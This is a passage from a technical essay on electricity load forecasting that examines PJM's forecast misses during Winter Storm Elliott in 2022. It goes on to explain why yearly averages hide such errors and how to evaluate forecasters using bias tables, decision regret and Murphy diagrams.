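At 10:14 am on 23 December, PJM called on its fastest reserves for the first of five times in two days. Shortly after 4 pm it began cutting exports, and around 5 pm it borrowed 1,500 MW of reserves from New York, New England and eastern Canada. At 5:30 pm it ordered plants to run above their normal maximum and called on customers who had agreed to reduce their use in an emergency. It expected those customers to reduce their use by 4,336 MW, but they reduced it by about 1,100 MW.

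At night PJM normally uses spare power to pump water into reservoirs that generate electricity at the next peak. This time load at 3 am was almost as high as the peak PJM had forecast for the day, so PJM could not refill them. At 4:20 am it called on every customer in the emergency scheme to cut their demand, expecting about 7,400 MW and getting about 2,400 MW. At 7:15 am it warned that it might lower the grid's voltage, which reduces demand slightly, and at 7:30 am it told the owners of its power lines to be ready to cut customers off. It never gave that order, and the emergency measures ended at 10 pm. *Winter Storm Elliott* (Bryson, Bielak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the energy price reached $3,700 per megawatt-hour.

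### Why the forecasts were too low

PJM already combined several models. It feeds them a weighted average of three companies' weather forecasts, with more weight on the companies that have done better. It then takes a weighted average of the models' load forecasts, which staff adjust by hand. PJM's report gives the models' training period, mid-2019 to mid-2022, but not their types.

Those three years contained no cold like this. They did not include the severe winters of 2014 and 2015, or 2016, the last year before 2022 in which Christmas Eve fell on a Saturday. Holidays normally lower load and cold raises it, but the models had no example of both effects at this strength.

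Staff adjustments improved PJM's forecast on the first day and probably worsened it on the second. PJM had tended to forecast too high over Christmas, and its staff had changed their procedures to correct for this. On the morning of 23 December, load was running below forecast. The staff concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would do so the next day too. They lowered the forecast peak for 24 December from 124,000 MW to 121,723 MW. Without that change, the forecast would have been about 7,100 MW too low instead of 9,390 MW.

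The models that coped best with the changed habits of the pandemic corrected themselves from their latest errors. Such a model might well have made the same mistake, because that morning's errors would have led it to adjust its forecast in the wrong direction.

Other operators did no better. The FERC inquiry collected 64 forecasts of peak load on the two days, made one to four days ahead by eight grid operators, and 56 were too low. The MAPE was 9.9%, whereas many of these operators aim to keep their error near or below 3%. Some operators reran their models with the actual temperatures and still got the load wrong, so errors in the weather forecasts explain only part of the miss.

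Heating explains some of the rest. When the temperature drops quickly, heaters run continuously instead of switching on and off. In severe cold, heat pumps also need backup from electric resistance heaters, and a home's hourly demand at −23 °C (−10 °F) can be up to four times its demand at freezing. Strong winds raise demand further by driving cold air into buildings.

Neither inquiry tested whether another kind of model would have done better. Forecasts from boosted trees would probably have been too low, since they level off beyond the coldest day in their training data. A regression would have extended its curve to lower temperatures, but if fitted to milder days it would miss much of the extra demand from backup heating. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, extends regressions in this way for its winter planning. It fits them to three years of data, then applies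 them to temperatures going back to 1960 to estimate how much power today's customers would have used. This covers far more cold days than three years of load data, but it relies on the curve being accurate at low temperatures.

The 64 forecasts are weak evidence for ranking models because one storm hit all eight operators on one holiday weekend, so their errors are closer to a single observation than to 64. They do show that neighbouring grids can all forecast too low at the same time, which undermines any plan to cover a shortfall with imports. The problem isn't unique to this storm, as FERC's team reports that some operators in the area had forecast too low in four of the last five extreme cold spells.

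### Plant failures and the load error

PJM could have managed its load error if its plants had run. On the evening of 23 December, the error used up about 9,000 MW of the 31,000 MW margin, and outages had grown by almost 20,000 MW since early morning. That left about 2,000 MW before any exports. PJM would have had about 11,000 MW to spare if load had matched the forecast, or about 22,000 MW if no more plants had failed, even with the load error. These figures are rough because the 158,000 MW depended on what owners had told PJM about their plants. By the next morning, outages had reached about 46,000 MW, nearly five times the load error.

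Some plant owners suspected that the low forecast had contributed to the outages. PJM replied that a higher forecast might have led it to schedule about 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants, but that those plants did not count towards the 46,000 MW. It added that "the load forecast did not make the generators perform poorly".

PJM's argument is convincing for frozen equipment but less so for fuel. According to FERC's team, many gas plants had not arranged their fuel in advance and could not buy any by the time they received orders to run. A higher forecast might have led PJM to issue some of those orders earlier. At 6 am on 24 December, fuel problems accounted for about 13,300 MW of PJM's outages, but nobody has estimated how much of that capacity would have been available with earlier orders.

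The Southwest Power Pool, which runs a grid in the central United States, told several gigawatts of mostly gas-fired plants days in advance that they would have to run, partly so that they could secure gas. PJM found that 70.5% of the units that had not run in the previous four weeks had an outage, compared with 45.5% of the others. Starting idle plants early might have revealed faults before the coldest hours, although the idle plants may also have been older or less reliable.

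Further south, utilities cut more than 5,400 MW of customer demand, the most that operators had ever deliberately cut in the eastern grid. TVA had lost almost 6,000 MW of generation by 8 am on 23 December, equal to nearly a fifth of its peak load. It cut about 1,500 MW of demand that day and more than 3,000 MW the next. Duke Energy's two utilities in the Carolinas cut almost 2,000 MW after losing about 2,000 MW of generation. South Carolina's regulatory staff listed five causes, the first being that Duke underestimated demand and failed to update its forecast and supply plans. The error in the demand forecast may therefore have mattered more at Duke than at PJM.

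PJM kept its own customers supplied partly by sending less power south. On 24 December it cut more than 45,000 MWh of exports but continued some deliveries to neighbours that were already cutting off customers.

### How a yearly average records the storm

Chen (2023), in *System Operations Report*, gives PJM's average hourly error for June 2023 as 1.79%. Suppose PJM's error was 1.79% on 363 days of a year and 7% on the two storm days. The yearly MAPE is then

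(363 × 1.79% + 2 × 7%) / 365 = 1.82%

The storm adds 0.03 percentage points to the yearly average error. December's average would rise only to 2.1%, which would look like that of a slightly difficult month. The yearly RMSE rises by only about 2.4% if the ordinary errors follow a bell curve.

Yearly MAPE is so insensitive to errors on a few days that an operator who relies on it can choose the wrong model. Suppose model A has an error of 1.79% on ordinary days and forecasts both storm days perfectly, while model B has an error of 1.75% on ordinary days and 7% on both storm days. Over the year, model A's MAPE is 1.780% and model B's is 1.779%, so model B ranks first. The operator would give up two perfect forecasts in an emergency for an improvement of 0.04 percentage points on days when the error hardly mattered.

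### What the inquiries changed

FERC's team recommended that operators find out what drives their load in extreme cold, study their past under-forecasts and share what works. It saw AI analysis of smart-meter data as a promising way to learn which customers heat with electricity. Operators that understood the forecasts they bought from outside companies did somewhat better than those that treated them as a "black box". The team warned that accurate load forecasts alone could not have made up for the lost plants.

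The two utilities that added a margin to their forecasts, Santee Cooper in South Carolina and one in Kentucky, had the lowest errors on 24 December. This is weak evidence for a permanent margin, because almost any upward adjustment would have helped on a day when nearly every forecast was too low. Santee Cooper still had to cut off 86 MW of customer demand for 15 minutes that morning, after losing more than 800 MW of generating capacity.

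The team also wants operators to plan for a wider range of outcomes several days before severe cold. The Southwest Power Pool already did this. Its staff group past errors in forecasts of load, wind and plant availability by the weather at the time, then estimate the likely shortfall for every hour of the next seven days. Operators see a middle case, a 90% case and a 99.5% case, and can bring slow-starting plants online in time. This is the quantile approach from earlier sections, but the margin covers plant failures as well as load.

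PJM hired an independent party to study its load forecasting and began reviewing when to schedule extra reserves before severe weather. It also proposed considering plant schedules that cover several days, so that owners would know earlier how much gas to buy. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Recommendations* (2024) records that all 30 of its recommendations became action items. Only later cold spells will show whether the forecasting has improved, and PJM would need to score those days separately because they would barely change a yearly average.

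## A set of measures that holds up across uses

Scoring storm days separately would fix one fault of a yearly average, but a grid operator, a supplier and a battery owner may still each need a different forecaster. An evaluation for all three needs several measures, and its organizers should choose them before they see any forecasts.

### Two meanings of "robust"

Statisticians call a measure robust if a few extreme values barely change it, as with the median. In the invented year with 363 ordinary days and two storm days, the median daily error would be 1.79% whether PJM missed the storm peaks by 7% or by 70%. Robustness helps when the extreme values are faulty data, but does harm when they are the most costly errors.

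*Imbalance Reserves (IR) Mosaic Parameter Results and Summary* (Steckel, 2025) describes how California's grid operator separates the two kinds of extreme value. A clustering algorithm flags unusual errors, and staff then look for a cause, such as an outdated forecast or a metering fault. In one area, 21 and 22 June both had monsoon weather, but the algorithm flagged only the 22nd, when there was a known computer fault. An analyst who removes errors by cause rather than size can then use a measure that responds fully to the remaining large errors.

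For choosing a forecaster, the more important kind of robustness is a ranking that changes little when the use, the test period or the cost assumptions change. A ranking by median error can easily fail that test, because the median does not reflect the size of the errors in the few hours that determine an operator's cost.

### Building the evaluation

Every forecaster covers the same hours, for at least a full year, using only information available at the deadline. The analyst then does the following:

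1. Calculate each forecast's skill against last week's load and against a regression tuned as carefully as its rivals. The regression shows whether a more complicated model is worth maintaining.
2. Average the signed errors by hour, season and temperature band. The bands should use forecast temperature. Days that turn out hotter than forecast usually bring more load than forecast too, so sorting by measured temperature makes even a good load model look biased.
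3. Compare the highest forecast load of each day with the highest actual load, and separately compare the hours in which they fall. This avoids the double penalty.
4. For quantile forecasts, report pinball loss and coverage, the share of hours in which load stayed below the forecast.
5. Report unusual days separately.
6. Simulate at least two decisions that respond differently to errors, such as starting power plants and scheduling a battery, and report the regret for each.

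Averages over small groups of days are unreliable. If daily errors in a temperature band have a standard deviation of 400 MW, the average over 20 days has a standard error of about 90 MW, so an apparent bias of less than about 180 MW could be due to chance.

Measures of protection against shortfalls should also be reported with the forecast's bias. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* retrained neural networks for California's grid with a loss function that emphasizes high quantiles. For iTransformer, the reserve needed to cover 99.5% of past shortfalls fell from 28.7% of the forecast to 13.8%. But on average, the forecast went from 109 MW too high to 1,862 MW too high. California's load averages roughly 25,000 MW, so forecasting higher, which the paper calls "fake safety", accounts for about half of the improvement.

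Adding a penalty for bias cut iTransformer's excess to 456 MW and raised its reserve requirement only to 15.2%. With the same penalty, PowerMamba's forecasts went from 371 MW too high to 2,027 MW too high, and its MAPE rose from 4.0% to 9.0%. Its reserve requirement was then the lowest of all, at 7.4%, so a ranking by reserve alone would have put it first despite these larger errors.

### Choosing the unusual days

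Judging forecasts of extreme load only on the days when load turned out to be extreme can reward the wrong forecaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this in a simulation where outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster always forecast the true mean of each outcome's distribution, and another, the "extremist", always added 2.5 to that mean. The extremist's MAE was about four times as large over all cases (2.51 against 0.64), but smaller over the highest 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35).

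The extremist scores best because chance pushed most of the highest outcomes above what anyone could have foreseen, so a forecast that is always too high looks better on them. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters can exploit this, since someone whose work is reviewed only after a disaster loses nothing by exaggerating. The results for high-demand hours in the benchmark by Chattopadhyay and colleagues have the same weakness.

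Lerch and colleagues find that sorting days by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the problem. When several forecasters are compared, the sorting rule should not depend on any one of them, because that forecaster could then influence which days count. The rule could select public holidays, days with official weather warnings and days when the forecast temperature lies outside the range of the training data. Christmas 2022 would have qualified, since PJM knew on 22 December that severe cold was coming.

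### Two forecasters compared

Suppose a grid has a load of 20,000 MW in four evening hours on each of 40 days that the weather service forecast to be hot, and 12,000 MW in the other 8,600 hours of the year. Three forecasts are available:

- Forecaster A misses by 180 MW in ordinary hours, too high as often as too low. On hot evenings A is too low by the same amount all evening, 1,000 MW on 20 of them and 200 MW on the other 20.
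- Forecaster B misses by 240 MW in ordinary hours, also in both directions equally. On hot evenings B is 400 MW too high in two hours and 400 MW too low in the other two.
- A tuned regression misses by 220 MW in ordinary hours, in both directions equally, and is 500 MW too low on every hot evening.

Repeating last week's load as the forecast gives a mean absolute error (MAE) of 600 MW. A supplier always pays $5 for each megawatt-hour of error, whether the forecast is too high or too low. A grid operator also pays $5 in ordinary hours, but on hot evenings each surplus megawatt-hour costs $20 and each missing one costs $80, the price of running spare turbines. A second operator has only 500 MW of spare turbines and pays $2,000 for each missing megawatt-hour they can't cover.

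| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE (%) | 1.53 | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| Skill against last week's load | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Mean error, whole year (MW) | +11 | 0 | +9 |
| Mean error, hot evenings (MW) | +600 | 0 | +500 |
| Regret, supplier ($ million) | 8.2 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Regret, operator with turbines to spare ($ million) | 15.4 | 13.5 | 15.9 |
| Regret, operator with few turbines ($ million) | 92.2 | 13.5 | 15.9 |

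A has the lowest MAPE and a bias of only 11 MW over the whole year. Its 600 MW bias on hot evenings appears only when the analyst looks at those evenings separately. B has a higher MAPE than the regression but costs both operators the least.

For the operator with turbines to spare, the ranking depends on the assumptions. B is cheaper than A only if a missing megawatt-hour on a hot evening costs more than about $50, and in a mild year with 20 hot evenings, A would be slightly cheaper ($11.7 million against $12.0 million). For the operator with few turbines, B would still be much cheaper in the mild year, at $12.0 million against $50.1 million.

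A utility with an 800 MWh battery would rank the forecasts differently again. With A's forecast, which is flat across the evening, it would discharge 200 MW in every hour and cut the peak to 19,800 MW. With B's, it would discharge the whole battery in the two hours with the higher forecast, and the peak would stay at 20,000 MW.

| User | Better choice | How firm the choice is |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier with equal costs in both directions | A | Holds in hot and mild years |
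| Operator with few spare turbines | B | Holds in hot and mild years |
| Operator with turbines to spare | B, narrowly | Reverses in a mild year or if shortfalls are cheap |
| Owner of a battery that follows a plan | A | Depends on the shape of the evening forecast, not its level |

The errors in the table also suggest that correcting A would be better than choosing between A and B as they stand. If the operator adds 600 MW to A's forecast on evenings forecast to be hot, A's errors on those evenings become 400 MW in either direction. A's regret falls to $10.9 million for both operators, below B's, and the supplier and the battery owner lose nothing. Unlike a hidden margin, this correction removes bias from the forecast. The operator should estimate it from one summer and test it on another.

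### Murphy diagrams

Regret requires costs, and often nobody knows them. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, propose a graph that shows whether the ranking depends on them. Suppose an operator starts an extra plant whenever the forecast exceeds some threshold θ. If the forecast is for the quantile with probability q, the score in each hour is

q if forecast ≤ θ < load (a needed plant is off)
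1 − q if load ≤ θ < forecast (an unneeded plant is on)
0 otherwise

This is the regret of that one decision, apart from a constant factor. Averaging it over all hours and plotting the average against θ gives a Murphy diagram. Ehm and colleagues named the diagram after a meteorologist who had drawn similar graphs. The area under the curve is the pinball loss, so the pinball loss weights all thresholds equally.

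In the invented example, with equal costs for the two mistakes, the height of each curve depends only on the number of hours in which the forecast and the load fall on opposite sides of the threshold:

| Threshold (MW) | Hours wrong, A | Hours wrong, B |
|---|---|---|
| 11,800 | 0 | 4,300 |
| 19,500 | 80 | 0 |
| 19,900 | 160 | 80 |
| 20,200 | 0 | 80 |

The curves cross, so the better forecast depends on the threshold. B is better for an operator whose last slow plant is needed above 19,500 MW, and A is better for one whose decision threshold is 11,800 MW. If one forecaster's curve were never above the other's, that forecaster would be at least as good for every decision based on that quantile. The analyst can check this exactly by comparing the scores only at the values that the forecasts and loads took.

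For a load forecast, the horizontal axis is in megawatts and the choice of q fixes the cost ratio. To cover other cost ratios, the analyst can draw a diagram for each of several quantiles. Alternatively, the analyst can fix the threshold, ask each forecaster for the probability that load will exceed it, and plot the score against every cost ratio from 0 to 1. Ehm and colleagues show that the two methods agree. For example, starting a plant when the 91% quantile is above 20,000 MW is the same as starting it when the chance of exceeding 20,000 MW is more than 9%.

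Reading the diagram at high thresholds focuses on dangerous loads while still counting every day, so it also avoids the forecaster's dilemma. A forecast of 25,000 MW all year would be wrong at the 20,200 MW threshold in every hour.

One forecast sometimes beats another under every suitable score. Ehm and colleagues compared two forecasts of the 90% quantile of wind speed at a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest over 5,136 hours. Both had good coverage (89.7% and 90.9%), but one was lower on average (9.2 against 9.7 metres per second) and did better in the diagram. When they compared two surveys of expected US inflation, the curves crossed, and the 95% confidence bands for the difference included zero at every threshold. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) calls a win under every suitable score a "rare situation".

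*Robust modelling framework for short-term forecasting of global horizontal irradiance* (2022) uses Murphy diagrams to compare solar forecasts, and *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) extends them to the average of the worst outcomes, scored together with the matching quantile. But they can't replace the bias tables. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that a forecast that is systematically too high or too low will score worse on the diagram, but the diagram doesn't show that bias is the cause.

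### What operators and regulators have adopted

California's grid operator, CAISO, comes closest to such a set of measures. In 2026 it moved its forecast statistics to a new quarterly public meeting, where it reports the MAE and MAPE of load forecasts for each area and, for California, the MAPE in the peak hour. None of these measures shows whether forecasts were too high or too low, and scoring hours selected by actual load slightly favours forecasts that run high.

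For reserves against forecast errors, it reports coverage, the average requirement, and the exceedance, or how far errors went beyond the reserve when it was too small. It also divides the average requirement by the matching percentile of the errors that occurred, and expects a ratio near 1. This ratio shows whether the requirement fell because the method improved or because the quarter was easier. If the requirement falls but the ratio rises, errors have shrunk faster than the reserves.

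For 2025–26, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, stopped judging the national grid operator, NESO, against preset benchmarks for measures such as demand forecasting error. NESO's *Monthly Incentives October 2025 Report* (2025) gives an error of 711 MW for the month. That figure alone doesn't show whether NESO forecast well, since it was the UK's third dullest October on record and rooftop and other small solar installations produced little. NESO still calculates a benchmark for the cost of balancing the grid from wind output and wholesale prices. In October the benchmark was £251 million and the actual cost was £326 million. A regression given the same weather forecasts as NESO could serve as a similar benchmark for demand.

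National Grid DSO, a local network operator, relies on a single average to judge its short-term load forecasts. Its *DSO Key Performance Indicators* sets a MAPE target of 40% for 2025/26, and the figure for the last quarter was 44%. Small local loads are hard to forecast, so a large percentage isn't surprising, but MAPE's bias toward low forecasts is also strongest for such loads. Suppose each load follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5. Forecasting the median gives a MAPE of 43%. Cutting every forecast by 22% lowers the MAPE to 38%, which would meet the target but leave the operator less prepared for overloads. Nothing suggests that National Grid DSO does this.

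### Objections to using many measures

A forecasting contract needs a single score. The economist Andrew Patton argues that anyone who buys forecasts should announce the exact loss function in advance, and Ehm and colleagues, who quote him, agree when payment depends on the result. A contract can base payment on one score that fits the buyer's costs, such as pinball loss at the right quantile, and set limits on bias and coverage as conditions.

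California's grid operator compares settings for its reserve calculation with a single score, the Hscore. It combines three measures (coverage, requirement and exceedance), each calculated in both directions, for all hours and for peak hours, and for seven areas, giving 84 values. Staff rescale these so that lower is better, then average them. Steckel presents the score as a compromise between comparing the measures separately and running a full simulation of production costs, which is more informative but harder to build and run.

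The score has limits as a contract measure. It is meaningful only in comparison with scores built the same way, so it can't serve as a fixed target, and its equal weights are an assumption about costs. The staff also considered its components when making decisions, and rejected a tighter cap on reserves because coverage in several areas fell further below the 97.5% target and exceedance rose more than the requirement fell.

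Using many measures also makes it easier to report only the flattering ones. A bias table with 24 hours, four seasons and five temperature bands has 480 cells, and about 24 of them would look biased at the 5% level even if the forecast had no bias. Evaluators can guard against both problems by publishing the measures, groups, reference forecasts and test period beforehand, using a few broad groups, and reporting every result. Publishing the hourly forecasts lets others check the results. Requiring a single measure doesn't prevent selection, because a vendor can choose whichever average its model does best on.

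Regret depends on an assumed cost model, but so do the usual averages. Using MAE amounts to assuming that every megawatt of error costs the same, at any hour and in either direction. With a simulation, the analyst can at least state the assumptions and report the cost at which the ranking reverses, such as the $50 in the example.

Regret needs careful calculation. In the simulations by Abolghasemi and Bean, one team's forecasts had a lower MAE than Bean's own (68 against 78 kW) but led to a more expensive schedule ($35,040 against $34,252). The 2.3% difference in cost is within the solver's margin of error, so the solver alone could have produced this reversal in ranking.
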